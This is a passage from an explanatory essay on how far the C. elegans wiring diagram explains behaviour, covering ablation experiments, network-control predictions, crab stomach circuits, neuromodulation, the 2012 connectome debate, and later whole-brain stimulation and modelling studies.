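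Defecation is another case in which nobody could have safely assumed a connection's sign. Towlson and Barabási describe how killing the neurons AVL and DVB, singly or together, disrupts the muscle contractions that expel waste. Both neurons release GABA, which usually inhibits. Here it seems to excite the muscles, because their contraction depends on these neurons.

Killing neurons had its own limits, mainly because worms have so many backups. No neuron in the pharynx is necessary for its pumping, and only one of them, M4, is necessary for a worm to grow into a fertile adult. Whether a larva becomes a dauer, a hardy larval form, depends on four classes of sensory neuron. Killing all four sends a larva into the dauer stage whatever its surroundings. Killing fewer does not have the same effect, so an experimenter who tested these neurons one by one could have concluded that none of them mattered.

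In *Lateral Facilitation between Primary Mechanosensory Neurons Controls Nose Touch Perception*, Chatzigeorgiou and Schafer (2011) recorded neural activity and found that touch neurons help each other detect touch on the nose, which the laser experiments had not shown. They studied sensory neurons in the head that respond to harsh touch over a wide area but to gentle touch only at the tip of the nose. The harsh response needs only the neurons' own force-sensitive channels, while the gentle response also needs input from other touch neurons, which connect to them through a hub of gap junctions. Signals run both ways through the hub, so each kind of sensor makes the other more responsive, and the network responds best when several detect a touch together.

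### Predicting a neuron's role from the wiring alone

In all these cases, researchers used the map to choose experiments and the experiments to find out what the neurons did. In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017) tried to predict the result of killing a neuron before anyone had done it. This is the most successful prediction from the worm's wiring.

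Yan and colleagues asked how many of the worm's 95 body muscles the touch neurons could, in principle, move independently of one another. A simpler test would be to delete each neuron class from the map and check whether signals can still get from the touch neurons to the muscles. But the wiring is so dense that signals get through whichever class is deleted, so that test would not identify any class as important.

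Suppose neuron 1 contacts neurons 2 and 3 with strengths of 2 and 5. Whatever neuron 1 does, the activity of neuron 3 changes 2.5 times as much as that of neuron 2. A signal reaches both, but no signal can move one without the other. For the whole worm, the group wrote

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

where x lists the activity of every neuron and muscle, A is the connection matrix, B selects the touch neurons that receive the stimulus u, and C selects the muscles. The number of independently controllable muscles is the rank of the matrix [CB, CAB, CA²B, …], that is, the number of its rows that are not combinations of other rows. Each further power of A adds routes that are one connection longer. The equations treat neurons as linear, which they are not, but the method does not need the strengths or signs of the connections. It depends only on which connections exist.

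The analysis found 89 controllable muscles in the intact worm. Yan and colleagues then deleted each of 103 classes of neuron in turn. Most deletions made no difference, but deleting any one of nine classes reduced the number. Eight of those classes, the interneuron AVA and seven classes of motor neuron, were already known to be involved in movement, but the ninth, PDB, was not. The group then repeated the analysis with motor neurons as the targets instead of muscles, which added AVB, AVD and PVC from the touch circuit, for a total of 12 classes.

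PDB matters because it is one of five motor neurons that carry independent signals to seven muscles near the tail, so at most five of those muscles can move independently. Without PDB, signals still reach all seven, but at most four can move independently. The same reasoning distinguishes between the six DD motor neurons, which look much alike in the map. In one region of the body, 13 motor neurons serve 15 muscles, so losing DD04, DD05 or DD06 reduces the worm's control. Elsewhere, 27 neurons serve 16 muscles, so the worm can lose DD01, DD02 or DD03 without this effect.

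Yan and colleagues tested both predictions with a laser. They killed PDB in 43 worms and compared them with 35 that had undergone the procedure without losing the cell. Worms normally make their sharpest turns towards the belly side. The intact worms did so 81.9% of the time and the worms without PDB 63.8%, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 2,000 trials. *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework* (Towlson, Vértes and colleagues, 2018) gives the figures as 86% and 66%, a similar drop. Yan's group also tested four of the six DD neurons. Worms without DD04 or DD05 had stiffer tails, while worms without DD02 or DD03 showed no significant change.

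Eleven of the 12 classes were already known, so finding them shows that the method is sensible, but they were not predictions. PDB was a real prediction, though perhaps not a very risky one, because PDB contacts muscles directly and a motor neuron might be expected to affect movement. The DD result is more striking because the method predicted which of several similar neurons would not matter. But the group measured posture with four standard body shapes, and the one that revealed the DD defect mainly reflects movement of the head and tail. Towlson and colleagues acknowledge that these shapes may detect defects in some muscles more easily than in others. The group might therefore have missed a subtle defect in the middle of the body, where DD02 and DD03 act.

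The data were also a weakness, because the map the group used fills in some contacts between motor neurons and muscles with averages from similar neurons. To check how much such errors could matter, Yan and colleagues altered the wiring at random. Most of the predictions held when as many as 100 connections were changed, and later when 420 weak ones, about 14% of the network, were deleted. The prediction for AVA was the least stable. Towlson and colleagues also suspect that the analysis overestimated control by treating each gap junction as two ordinary connections. With gap junctions left out, the analysis still made all the original predictions and added several more neurons.

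The larger limitation is that the method predicts losses of muscle control rather than changes in behavior. It predicted that losing the neuron PDB would reduce control over certain muscles, but not that the worm would lose its preference for turning towards the belly, which Yan and colleagues discovered by watching. The method also cannot distinguish two behaviors that use the same sensory neurons and the same muscles. It meets part of the test for an explanation very well, since it is compact and gets interventions right, but it does not explain why a touch on the head sends the worm backwards.

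Towlson and Barabási have since extended the analysis to every possible pair and triplet of neurons. Apart from the trivial case of the two tail touch neurons, removing both neurons reduces control of the muscles in 57 of 38,781 pairs where removing either one alone does not. Of about 3.6 million triplets, only 46 reduce control when removed even though no single neuron or pair within them does, and another 1,381 reduce it by more than the smaller combinations would explain. These predictions are useful because experimenters could never search so many combinations blindly.

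### The account in 2013 and since

By 2013, biologists had linked more than 70 of the worm's 118 neuron classes, over 60%, to at least one behavior. This is a great achievement, given that the worm's neurons were too small to record from when the map appeared. But the standard is modest, because a class counts if its loss changes some behavior, even if nobody knows what the neurons compute or what else they do.

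The list has grown since then. In December 2013, *The Caenorhabditis elegans interneuron ALA is (also) a high-threshold mechanosensor* reported that ALA, previously classed as an interneuron, also senses touch, and that killing it affects egg-laying. The neuron PDB followed in 2017. More recently, Sar and colleagues listed 123 neurons, 41% of the worm's 302, in five well-studied circuits for moving forwards, moving backwards, sensing chemicals, sensing touch and steering along chemical gradients. Their count leaves out feeding, egg-laying and even some motor neurons with well-established roles in crawling, so it does not mean that the earlier figure was too high. In *Vulnerability-Based Critical Neurons, Synapses, and Pathways in the Caenorhabditis elegans Connectome*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2016) still described the specific functions of every neuron and synapse as unclear, and Emmons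 wrote much the same in 2024.

Researchers knew far less about the connections than about the neurons. In 2013 they still didn't know what most connections did, or whether most synapses between neurons were excitatory or inhibitory. This was largely because their main method was to kill neurons with a laser. Killing PLM removes all 31 of its synapses at once, so the result shows what the neuron does but not what any one synapse contributes. The revised map has 2,194 chemical connections between pairs of neurons and 514 pairs joined by gap junctions. Testing one of these connections requires silencing it while leaving the neurons at both ends working.

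## Why one wiring diagram allows many behaviors, as argued up to 2013

### The crab's stomach

Worm biologists had a nearly complete list of connections but did not know whether most of them were excitatory or inhibitory. Researchers who studied crabs and lobsters worked out small circuits in the 1960s and 1970s by recording electrically from one identified neuron after another, so they learned what a connection did as they found it. Their best-known circuit is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that moves the animal's stomach.

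The ganglion produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm filters food, repeats about once a second in crabs and runs continuously. The gastric mill rhythm moves the teeth inside the stomach. It is about ten times slower and starts only when sensory neurons activate other cells that release neuromodulators into the ganglion.

All the chemical synapses between these neurons are inhibitory. The neurons can still produce a rhythm because many of them rebound, firing a burst when inhibition ends. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) describes how this works in the pyloric circuit. A pacemaker group of one AB neuron and two PD neurons bursts on its own and silences two other types, LP and PY. When the burst ends, LP rebounds first and PY follows, and then the pacemaker bursts again. LP goes first because most of its inhibition comes from AB,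 whose synapses act and wear off quickly, while most of PY's comes from PD, whose synapses are slower.

This is a good explanation by the standard of the first section, since it is short and predicts the effect of weakening a particular synapse. But it depends on the strength and speed of the synapses and the neurons' tendency to rebound, as well as the wiring. A connectome from electron microscopy would supply only the wiring and a rough guide to the synapses' strengths.

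The wiring does not show which neurons belong to which rhythm. Textbooks divide the ganglion into a pyloric circuit and a gastric circuit, but many connections run between the two, and many neurons can fire in time with either rhythm.

### How neuromodulators change the circuit

What a neuron in the ganglion does at a given moment depends largely on neuromodulators. Neurons often release these chemicals alongside an ordinary transmitter, but some come from cells that make no synapses, and others arrive in the blood. Neuromodulators spread beyond the point of release, so electron micrographs do not show which neurons they affect. Their effects last from seconds to hours.

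Every neuron and every synapse in the ganglion responds to at least one neuromodulator. Some synapses have no effect on the receiving neuron until a modulator strengthens them. Modulators also change the neurons, for example by switching a cell from steady firing to bursts. Modulators can therefore start or stop a rhythm, change its speed, or alter the order in which neurons fire.

Neuromodulators can also move a neuron from one rhythm to the other, as Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* describes. The two LPG neurons normally fire only with the pyloric rhythm, but one neuropeptide changes their electrical properties so that they fire in both rhythms at once.

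Neuromodulators have similar effects in much larger circuits. In the vertebrate retina, certain cells release dopamine around dawn, which switches the whole network from night vision to day vision. The dopamine does this partly by closing gap junctions that carry signals from the rods, which detect dim light. A wiring diagram of the retina would show those gap junctions whether they were open or closed.

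### The same rhythm from different settings

One wiring diagram can thus produce several behaviors. Circuits with very different settings can also produce the same behavior, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. Prinz's group tested the extent of degeneracy by simulating more than 20 million versions of the pyloric circuit.

They reduced it to three model neurons (the pacemaker, LP and PY) and seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five strengths from 0 to 100 nanosiemens, a unit for how easily current flows, and the three synapses onto PY had a sixth option. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their ion channels, the pores that carry current across a neuron's membrane. The synapses can combine in 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 ways and the neurons in 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 ways, which makes 20,250,000 circuits.

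| | Circuits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Neurons burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Timing also within the normal range for lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The normal range came from recordings of 99 lobsters, and a circuit had to fall within it on 15 measures, such as the length of each neuron's burst.

The 452,516 normal circuits had very little else in common. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the strongest value tested. Only the synapse from LP to PY had to be weak, as it is in real animals. It exceeded 3 nanosiemens in 0.1% of the normal circuits. Prinz and colleagues then picked a fast, a medium and a slow normal circuit and looked for others that matched each to within 10% on all 15 measures. They found 207 to 633 matches for each, and most synapses still covered the full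 range of strengths.

The 2.2% depends on which strengths the group decided to test, so it is not the chance that a randomly assembled circuit would work. The simulation also doesn't prove that real lobsters differ this much, although there was some evidence that they do, because earlier measurements of a single current in the same neuron had varied severalfold between animals. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether large databases of simulated circuits are an adequate way to settle how real ones are built. Prinz's group point out that a real circuit has to keep working under many different neuromodulators, which could rule out some of the settings that passed their test.

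Degenerate circuits can still have a compact explanation. The normal circuits tended to have strong fast inhibition and weak slow inhibition onto LP, and strong slow inhibition onto PY, a pattern that makes LP rebound first. The same reasoning easily explains some of the failures, such as two circuits with roughly the opposite pattern, in which PY fired before LP. But complete information did not automatically yield an explanation. The group had chosen every number themselves, yet they saw no obvious reason for what the neurons did in many other circuits. Five circuits with identical synapses but different neurons produced five different results, from a normal rhythm to one in which only LP fired.

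### Three ways to switch one neuron

In 2013 Gutierrez, O'Leary and Marder published a five-neuron model, loosely based on the crab's ganglion, that makes the ambiguity easy to see. Gutierrez and Marder (2014) describe its wiring in *Modulation of a Single Neuron Has State-Dependent Actions on Circuit Dynamics*. Two fast neurons, f1 and f2, inhibit each other and so take turns firing. Two slow neurons, s1 and s2, do the same at a lower rate. A hub neuron, whose natural rate is between those of the two pairs, links them. Gap junctions connect the hub to f2 and s2, while f1 and s1 inhibit it.

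Because f1 is active when f2 is silent, its inhibition and the gap junction with f2 both encourage the hub to fire in time with f2. The connections from the slow pair likewise encourage it to fire in time with s2. The hub can't follow both, and which pair wins depends on the strengths:

| Setting | The hub fires with |
|---|---|
| Starting strengths | The slow pair |
| Weaker inhibition from f1 and s1 onto the hub | The fast pair |
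| Weaker gap junctions | The fast pair |
| Weaker inhibition within each pair | The fast pair |

The wiring is the same in all four rows, so no one could tell from the diagram alone which rhythm the hub belongs to. Recording the hub as it switched would not reveal which of the three changes had caused the switch, although each would require a different modulator or a different site of action.

The hub's own properties also affect the circuit's behavior. Gutierrez and Marder compared two versions of the hub that fired at almost the same rate when isolated, 0.571 and 0.579 cycles per second, but differed in their ion channels, with one having much more calcium current. In the circuit, with every synapse set identically, the hub with more calcium current produced long, large pulses that synchronized f2 and s2 with it. This kept s1 from recovering from inhibition, so s1 fell silent. The other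 hub barely reached its threshold, and inhibition from s1 suppressed it on every second fast cycle, so it joined the slow rhythm.

They then tried 143 hubs with different channels but nearly the same natural rate. With strong inhibition onto the hub and weak gap junctions, almost all joined the slow pair. With weak inhibition and strong gap junctions, some joined the slow pair and some the fast pair, a few brought all five neurons to a single rate, and others produced patterns too irregular to classify. Gutierrez and Marder conclude that a connectome would adequately describe the circuit in its stable state but not in its sensitive one, and that neuromodulators can move it between the two. This seems to slightly overstate what a connectome can do, because a wiring diagram would not show which state the circuit was in.

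These are simulations, but a 1996 experiment supported a similar point with living cells. Marder and two colleagues took two stomatogastric ganglion neurons with no synapse between them and used a computer to inject the currents each would have received if they inhibited each other. The neurons began to take turns firing. Changing the strength of the artificial synapses, or the amount of one current in a neuron's membrane, greatly altered the length of the cycle, so the wiring did not determine the rhythm even with only two neurons and synapses known to be inhibitory.

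### The same ambiguity in the worm

The worm's two ADL sensory neurons respond to C9, a pheromone that worms release, and help produce two opposing behaviors. Hermaphrodites of the standard laboratory strain back away from C9, while males gather in low concentrations of it. Hermaphrodites with a weakened version of the gene *npr-1* are usually indifferent to C9. They also gather in groups when feeding, which the standard strain rarely does.

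The map shows that ADL makes chemical synapses onto AVA and AVD, the interneurons that drive backward movement in the touch circuit. Gap junctions also connect it to RMG, a neuron at the center of a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement with several other sensory neurons. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *Neuromodulatory State and Sex Specify Alternative Behaviors through Antagonistic Synaptic Pathways*, distinguished the effects of these two outputs. They placed a drop of C9 in front of a crawling worm and recorded whether it reversed. When they blocked ADL's chemical synapses with tetanus toxin, worms avoided C9 much less, but still avoided a concentrated glycerol solution, which a different neuron detects. The chemical synapses therefore drive avoidance, while the gap junctions with RMG oppose it and promote gathering.

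The *npr-1* gene determines which output dominates. It encodes NPR-1, a neuropeptide receptor that reduces RMG's activity. In the standard strain the receptor is highly active, so RMG is quiet and ADL's chemical synapses dominate. In *npr-1* mutants RMG is more active, and the worms ignore a weak dose of C9 that the standard strain avoids. Jang and colleagues restored the avoidance either by putting a working copy of the gene back into RMG or by strengthening ADL's chemical synapses without correcting the mutation.

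The *npr-1* mutants might have grown up with different wiring, so the group gave them a copy of the gene that only heat would switch on and let them grow to adulthood with that copy switched off. Thirty minutes of heat then fully restored the avoidance. This suggests that NPR-1 acts on the working circuit and not on how it develops.

NPR-1 also shows how one receptor can change several behaviors at once. RMG receives signals from neurons that detect oxygen, pheromones and harmful chemicals, so when NPR-1 turns RMG down, all of these neurons have less influence on gathering. Rockefeller University's *Research defines neurons that control sociability in worms* (2009) reports that genes and environment both act on RMG to change how sociable a worm is. Stressful conditions, for example, make even the standard strain gather. White and his colleagues had classed RMG as a motor neuron because it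 contacts muscle. Emmons has since found that it sends chemical synapses to more partners than any other neuron in the worm.

Later work revised part of this account. *Decoding a neural circuit controlling global animal state in C. elegans* (2015) notes that earlier researchers had inferred the role of the gap junctions from anatomy and genetics, without knowing whether, or in which direction, signals spread through the hub. They had also proposed that the sensory neuron ASK was one of the hub's main outputs, but worms without ASK still changed their movement normally in response to oxygen. Other experiments supported the central idea by showing that RMG needs a particular gap-junction protein to make worms gather. There is therefore good evidence that one set of connections supports both avoidance and gathering, but weaker evidence about how signals travel through the hub.

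### The debate of 2012 and 2013

These findings came out while neuroscientists were arguing over whether to map much larger brains. The best-known advocate was Sebastian Seung of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Scientific American's *The Age of Connectome* describes his goal as a machine that would take in brain tissue and produce a complete circuit diagram. At the time, even a complete map of the fruit fly brain seemed very ambitious.

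On 2 April 2012, Seung debated Anthony Movshon, a neurophysiologist at New York University, at Columbia University. National Geographic's *The Great Brain Debate* (2012) advertised the question as whether brain maps were the future of neuroscience or an empty promise. According to Hutton's *Brain Brawl*, Seung argued that neuroscientists stayed focused on small parts of the brain because they needed the next paper and the next grant. He thought tracing every connection was the best way to understand perception and memory. It might show how the brain stores a particular memory, or reveal faulty wiring behind schizophrenia and autism. NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012) notes that he was more cautious than in his book and his popular talk, and left out their larger claims about personal identity and immortality. He told the audience he hoped to map a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in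 his lifetime.

Movshon had two main objections. A connectome records the individual connections of one animal, but he thought the important questions were about patterns of wiring and activity that different brains share. He also doubted that seeing the connections would reveal the computation they carry out, and mentioned evidence that molecular switches inside neurons help maintain memories. As an example, he said the worm's connectome had not materially improved anyone's understanding of the animal and "by itself has not explained anything".

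Cornelia Bargmann, who was in the audience, disagreed. She told Scientific American that biologists had learned a lot of what they knew about the worm's rapid behaviors "through and with the connectome", and that her laboratory consulted it for every experiment. Martin Chalfie called it "absolutely critical" to his work on touch. But Bargmann did not want a "Manhattan Project" for connectomes either. She said that biologists already knew how to sequence DNA when the human genome project began, but that they were not yet good enough at reading wiring diagrams.

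They disagreed less about the facts than these remarks suggest. Movshon accepted that people had built many elegant experiments on the map, and Bargmann conceded with "through and with" that the map needed experiments. Movshon was right that the map explained nothing by itself, since even working out the touch circuit required a laser. But his claim that it had not materially improved understanding is hard to defend, given how much it had narrowed the search for that circuit. The more practical disagreement was over money and whether large mapping projects would achieve more than the many small laboratories Movshon preferred.

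### What the argument proves

In a 2013 paper on both the crab and the worm, Bargmann and Marder argued that inspecting a wiring diagram does not reveal how a circuit works, because each diagram encodes many possible outcomes. Their examples included ADL and the touch circuit, in which fewer than a tenth of the touch neurons' synapses are essential to the escape.

This argument against relying on inspection alone is close to conclusive. One clear case of the same wiring producing two behaviors is enough to refute the claim that wiring determines behavior. The pair of crab neurons joined by computer is such a case, and the worms that regained their avoidance after half an hour are very nearly another. A more accurate map of the same kind would not help, because the changes in these experiments were not in the wiring.

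Wiring can still help explain behavior when researchers combine it with other measurements. The work on ADL relied on the map to show that the neuron had two outputs and where each led. With one added fact about a receptor, researchers could predict which behavior a worm would choose. A diagram may allow thousands of circuits in principle while the animal uses only a few, and it is unclear from these examples how many extra facts a typical behavior requires. The examples come mostly from circuits that have to switch between behaviors, and the results with 143 hubs suggest that other circuits may be much less sensitive.

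Degeneracy is ambiguous in the same way. If thousands of different settings produce a normal rhythm, a modeller might predict the rhythm without measuring the settings of any real animal. But a model that produces the right rhythm through the wrong mechanism could fail to predict the effects of an intervention. The 143 hubs had nearly the same rate when isolated, yet many behaved differently once connected to other neurons. A good match to recorded activity is therefore weak evidence that a model works as the animal does, unless the model also predicts what happens when conditions change.

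Bargmann and Marder wanted researchers to record neural activity, silence single connections and track neuromodulators as they act. Most of this was out of reach in 2013. The worm has more than 100 neuropeptides, and a map of which neurons they could connect came only a decade later. Even so, Bargmann and Marder did not expect collecting data to be the greatest difficulty. A simulation of every connection would need an enormous number of assumptions about everything else, and might be as hard to understand as the animal. They wrote that neuroscience most needed a way for people to make sense of the results, or neuroscientists might build a machine that understood the brain better than they did, since people are bad at reasoning about many interacting nonlinear processes.

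## Measuring the living worm against its map, 2021 to 2026

### Identifying neurons by color

Bargmann and Marder had wanted recordings of neural activity to compare with the worm's wiring diagram. Within a few years of their 2013 paper, biologists could film most of the neurons in a worm's head at once with calcium imaging, which uses a fluorescent protein that brightens when calcium rises in an active cell. But the neurons appeared as flickering spots, and nobody could reliably tell which spot was which neuron, so researchers could not match the recordings to the wiring diagram.

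Eviatar Yemini and colleagues solved this problem in 2021 with NeuroPAL, a strain of worm whose neurons carry several more fluorescent proteins, in color combinations that help tell the neurons apart. Researchers record the neurons' activity, image their colors, and name each one by comparing its color, position and size with an atlas. Some neurons are still hard to name because they are dim or in a crowded part of the head.

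Yemini's group then compared the wiring with the activity and found no correlation. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, some neuroscientists could not believe this, while others saw it as the natural difference between hardware and software. A second team got the same result a year later. Even so, the wiring seemed to matter in a less direct way. Sar and colleagues cite imaging work in which highly connected neurons were strongly associated with brain-wide activity patterns, and inhibiting several of these hubs disrupted the patterns.

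The missing correlation is weaker evidence against the map than it may seem. The activity of two neurons can rise and fall together because a third drives both, with no synapse between them. A strong synapse can also leave no trace in a recording if the sending neuron stays quiet. Films of freely moving worms have the same limitation. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (2023) used them to build an atlas of how each class of neuron relates to the worm's movements, but only stimulation can show whether one neuron influences another.

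### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton stimulated most of the neurons in the worm's head. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a strain with the NeuroPAL colors, a calcium sensor and a light-sensitive protein system that activates a neuron when a laser hits it. The researchers held each worm still but awake for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds they aimed the laser at one neuron, usually chosen at random, and filmed the others. Each pulse lasted half a second or less and was tuned to produce about as much calcium activity as a natural odor does.

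They pooled the results from 113 worms. The head has 188 neurons, which form 35,156 ordered pairs of one neuron to stimulate and another to watch. The group measured 23,433 of these pairs, between 1 and 59 times each. In 1,310 pairs, or 6% of those measured, the second neuron responded reliably enough to count as functionally connected to the first. The group set the threshold so that about 5% of these connected pairs, some 65, should be false alarms.

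The true number of influences is probably much larger. The group separately tested for pairs that are functionally unconnected, and a large fraction of pairs passed neither test. Many of these pairs showed activity that would look like a response if seen on its own. The same stimulus could also produce a response on one trial and none on the next, and sometimes a response of the opposite sign.

The atlas provided direct measurements of whether connections were excitatory or inhibitory across much of the brain, which worm biologists had lacked since 1986. About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory. This is a lower bound, because inhibition can be seen only in a neuron that is already active. Several results agreed with earlier work. Stimulating AVE excited AVA, as expected of two neurons that both promote backward movement. Stimulating SAAD inhibited OLL, even though SAAD releases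 acetylcholine, which usually excites. Other researchers had predicted this from OLL's genes, which include one for a receptor that makes acetylcholine inhibitory.

A functional connection is the combined effect of every route between two neurons, so it may not involve direct contact. Pairs in direct contact were more likely to be functionally connected, and the likelihood fell as the shortest route on the map grew longer. The shortest route between functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps. But a large fraction of the pairs in direct contact had no functional connection.

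Some of these silent contacts may not be real connections in most worms. Randi and colleagues combined the maps of four animals and counted a pair as wired if even one synapse appeared in any of them. White's group had noticed that small, isolated synapses tend to differ between worms. It is unclear how much of the mismatch this explains.

### Why the model scored below zero

Synapse counts describe only the direct contact between two neurons, so comparing them with the measured responses would not be a fair test of the map. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, using equations similar to those used for the tap response. They took the connection strengths from synapse counts and the signs from gene expression, and chose common values for everything else. Then they stimulated each simulated neuron in turn and recorded the predicted voltage change in all the others.

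Pairs with a larger response in the simulation also tended to have a larger measured response. But the simulation predicted the sizes of the responses very badly, with an R² below zero.

R² compares a model's errors with those of a very lazy alternative, which guesses the average for every case:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and guessing the average response every time gives 0, so a negative R² means that the model did worse than that guess. Randi and colleagues multiplied the simulation's predictions by one common factor to convert volts into brightness, but did not add a constant to them. Suppose three measured responses are 4, 5 and 6 and the predictions are 1, 2 and 3. The best factor is about 2.29, which turns the predictions into 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9. Their squared errors add up to 3.86. Guessing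 5 every time gives a total of 2, so R² is 1 − 3.86/2, or −0.93, although the model put the three responses in the right order. A negative R² is therefore compatible with the simulation's partial success and does not show that the wiring is irrelevant.

The inferred signs and strengths of the connections were a likely source of error. For example, the map shows a synapse from AFD onto AIY, and the genes involved suggest that it is inhibitory, but AFD also releases a neuropeptide that makes the overall effect excitatory. The group therefore fitted the signs and strengths to the measured responses instead, still allowing only connections on the map. The agreement improved but remained poor.

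Researchers supplied the missing measurements here, as the first section called for, but the problem remained, at least with this model. One possible reason, which Randi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the equations and the remaining parameters were wrong. The other is that some signals travel between neurons outside their wired connections.

### Signals outside the wiring

In extrasynaptic signalling, neurons release chemicals that diffuse to cells the neurons do not touch. Neurons release many of these chemicals, including neuropeptides, dopamine and serotonin, from packets called dense-core vesicles. Worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* lack a protein that these vesicles need to release their contents. The mutants' ordinary synapses should still work, so comparing these worms with normal ones gives an idea of what the vesicles contribute.

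Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 *unc-31* mutants. Many functional connections survived, but a smaller proportion of neuron pairs were connected than in worms without the mutation. The mutants' responses also fitted the anatomical simulation better, though still poorly. Because the mutation removes wireless signals, the better fit suggests that these signals contribute to the mismatch between normal worms' responses and their wiring diagram.

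The clearest case is RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing synapses. Stimulating it excited the sensory neurons URX, ADL and AWB, though the simulation had predicted no response in any of them. The shortest routes from RID to these cells take two or three steps and depend on single synapses that appear in only one of the four mapped worms. But all three cells have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes, and their responses were weaker or absent in the mutants.

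The group then searched the whole atlas and found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in the mutants. In most of these pairs, the first neuron makes a peptide that the second can detect. The signals were also fast, some taking less than a second. These neuropeptides seemed to act much like ordinary transmitters, whereas neuroscientists had mostly thought of neuropeptides as slow modulators, like those that adjust the crab's stomach rhythms.

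Fifty-three pairs is about 4% of the functional connections, but the search would miss any pair that communicates through both wires and peptides, and any effect that takes longer than the 30 seconds between stimuli. It would also miss slow changes in how neurons respond, like the effect of the NPR-1 receptor on the RMG circuit.

In the same year, Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues published a map of the possible peptide signals between the worm's neurons. They used a record of the genes active in each type of neuron to identify the peptides and receptors it makes, and laboratory tests to determine which peptides activate which receptors. The map connects one neuron to another if the first makes a peptide and the second makes a matching receptor. The Transmitter reports that the worm's neurons have, on average, more of these connections than synaptic ones.

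A match between peptide and receptor shows only that a signal is possible. Whether it occurs depends on how much peptide the first neuron releases, when, and how far the peptide spreads. The neuropeptide map thus has the same weakness as the wiring diagram, but to a greater degree, since it rules out even fewer routes. Some of its predictions were right. It predicted that AVD, an interneuron in the touch circuit, would be among the 25 best-connected neurons and would respond to its own peptides. AVD appears often among the 53 pairs. Its left and right members have almost no wiring between them, yet stimulating the right one excited the left, and this effect disappeared in the mutants.

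The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous neural activity better than any version of the anatomy did. Randi and colleagues recorded spontaneous activity in other worms and tried to predict which neurons' activity would rise and fall together. Synapse counts did poorly, the simulation did somewhat better, and the measured responses did best, especially when the researchers assumed that a particular set of six neurons drove the rest. This is useful, but it predicts neural activity from other measurements of neural activity rather than from anatomy.

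All these results come from rather unhealthy worms. Their added genes slow them to 0.02 or 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, and the group held them still during the recordings. Some of the responses might be different in healthy worms that are free to crawl. The group also stimulated one neuron at a time, so the atlas does not show how signals combine.

### Modules and hubs

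The map and the atlas might agree about the brain's broader organization even if they disagree about individual pairs of neurons. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two as networks of the same 188 neurons. It used a statistical method that sorts neurons into communities, or modules, by their patterns of connection.

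| | Wiring | Signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 3,250 | 1,151 |
| Share of possible connections | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Communities | 20 | 6 |
| How much more often left-right twins share a community than not | 38 times | 2 times |

The communities in the two networks mostly did not match. They scored 0.105 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Making the method find the same number of communities in both networks did not improve the match. The exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, which had its own community in both. This makes sense because its neurons have only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. Even so, they exchanged more signals with other communities than those two connections would suggest.

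Dvali and colleagues also looked in each network for a "rich club", a set of hubs densely connected to one another. Only the AVE pair, which are among the neurons with the most connections in the wiring, were in both clubs. So a neuron's centrality in the wiring was a poor guide to its influence in these experiments.

Part of the disagreement is probably measurement noise. The left and right AVB neurons have similar wiring and the same role in forward movement, but they fall into different communities in the signalling analysis, where the right one is grouped with the neurons for backward movement. AVB is also among the dim neurons that Randi's group found hard to detect. Dvali and colleagues found that the mismatch persisted under stricter and looser definitions of a connection, so noise is unlikely to explain all of it, but some of the six communities may not be very meaningful.

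### A model that keeps to the wires

A month before the study of modules appeared, the same laboratory had posted a result that seems to point the other way. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, fitted a simple model to recordings from the signal atlas. In outline, it is:

x(t+1) = W x(t) + u(t) + noise

Here x lists the activity of the neurons, u is the stimulus, and W holds the strength and sign of every connection. An entry of W can be nonzero only if the connectome has a synapse between the corresponding neurons, and its value is fitted to the data.

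The group then stimulated neurons in the model and compared the results with responses from worms they had not used to fit it. The model predicted those responses 92% as well as a second set of measurements would. This does not mean it was 92% accurate, because worms respond differently from one another and from trial to trial, so even two sets of measurements match only partly. If two sets matched at 0.5, for instance, a model with a score of 92% would match at 0.46.

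The controls make this result important. A model with the same number of connections in scrambled positions did much worse. Adding connections that are not in the connectome did not improve performance, and The Transmitter reports that a model free to connect any neurons also performed poorly. When the researchers hid some neurons' activity, the model with the real wiring could also predict it accurately from the activity of the other neurons. The wiring diagram therefore contains a good deal of information about how signals travel, even though Yemini's group had found no trace of it in spontaneous activity.

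How can the wiring predict the signals so well if the two networks have different modules and different hubs? The answer is mostly that signals pass through chains of neurons. In a simple linear network, the total effect of each neuron on each other neuron is

R = W + W² + W³ + …

where, as in Yan's analysis, each further power of W adds routes one step longer. Suppose neuron A excites B with a strength of 0.5 and inhibits C with a strength of −0.3. B excites C with 0.6 and D with 0.4. Stimulating A affects C through B by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which exactly cancels the direct inhibition. It affects D by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

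| From A to | On the wiring diagram | Measured response |
|---|---|---|
| B | Connected | 0.5 |
| C | Connected | 0 |
| D | Not connected | 0.2 |

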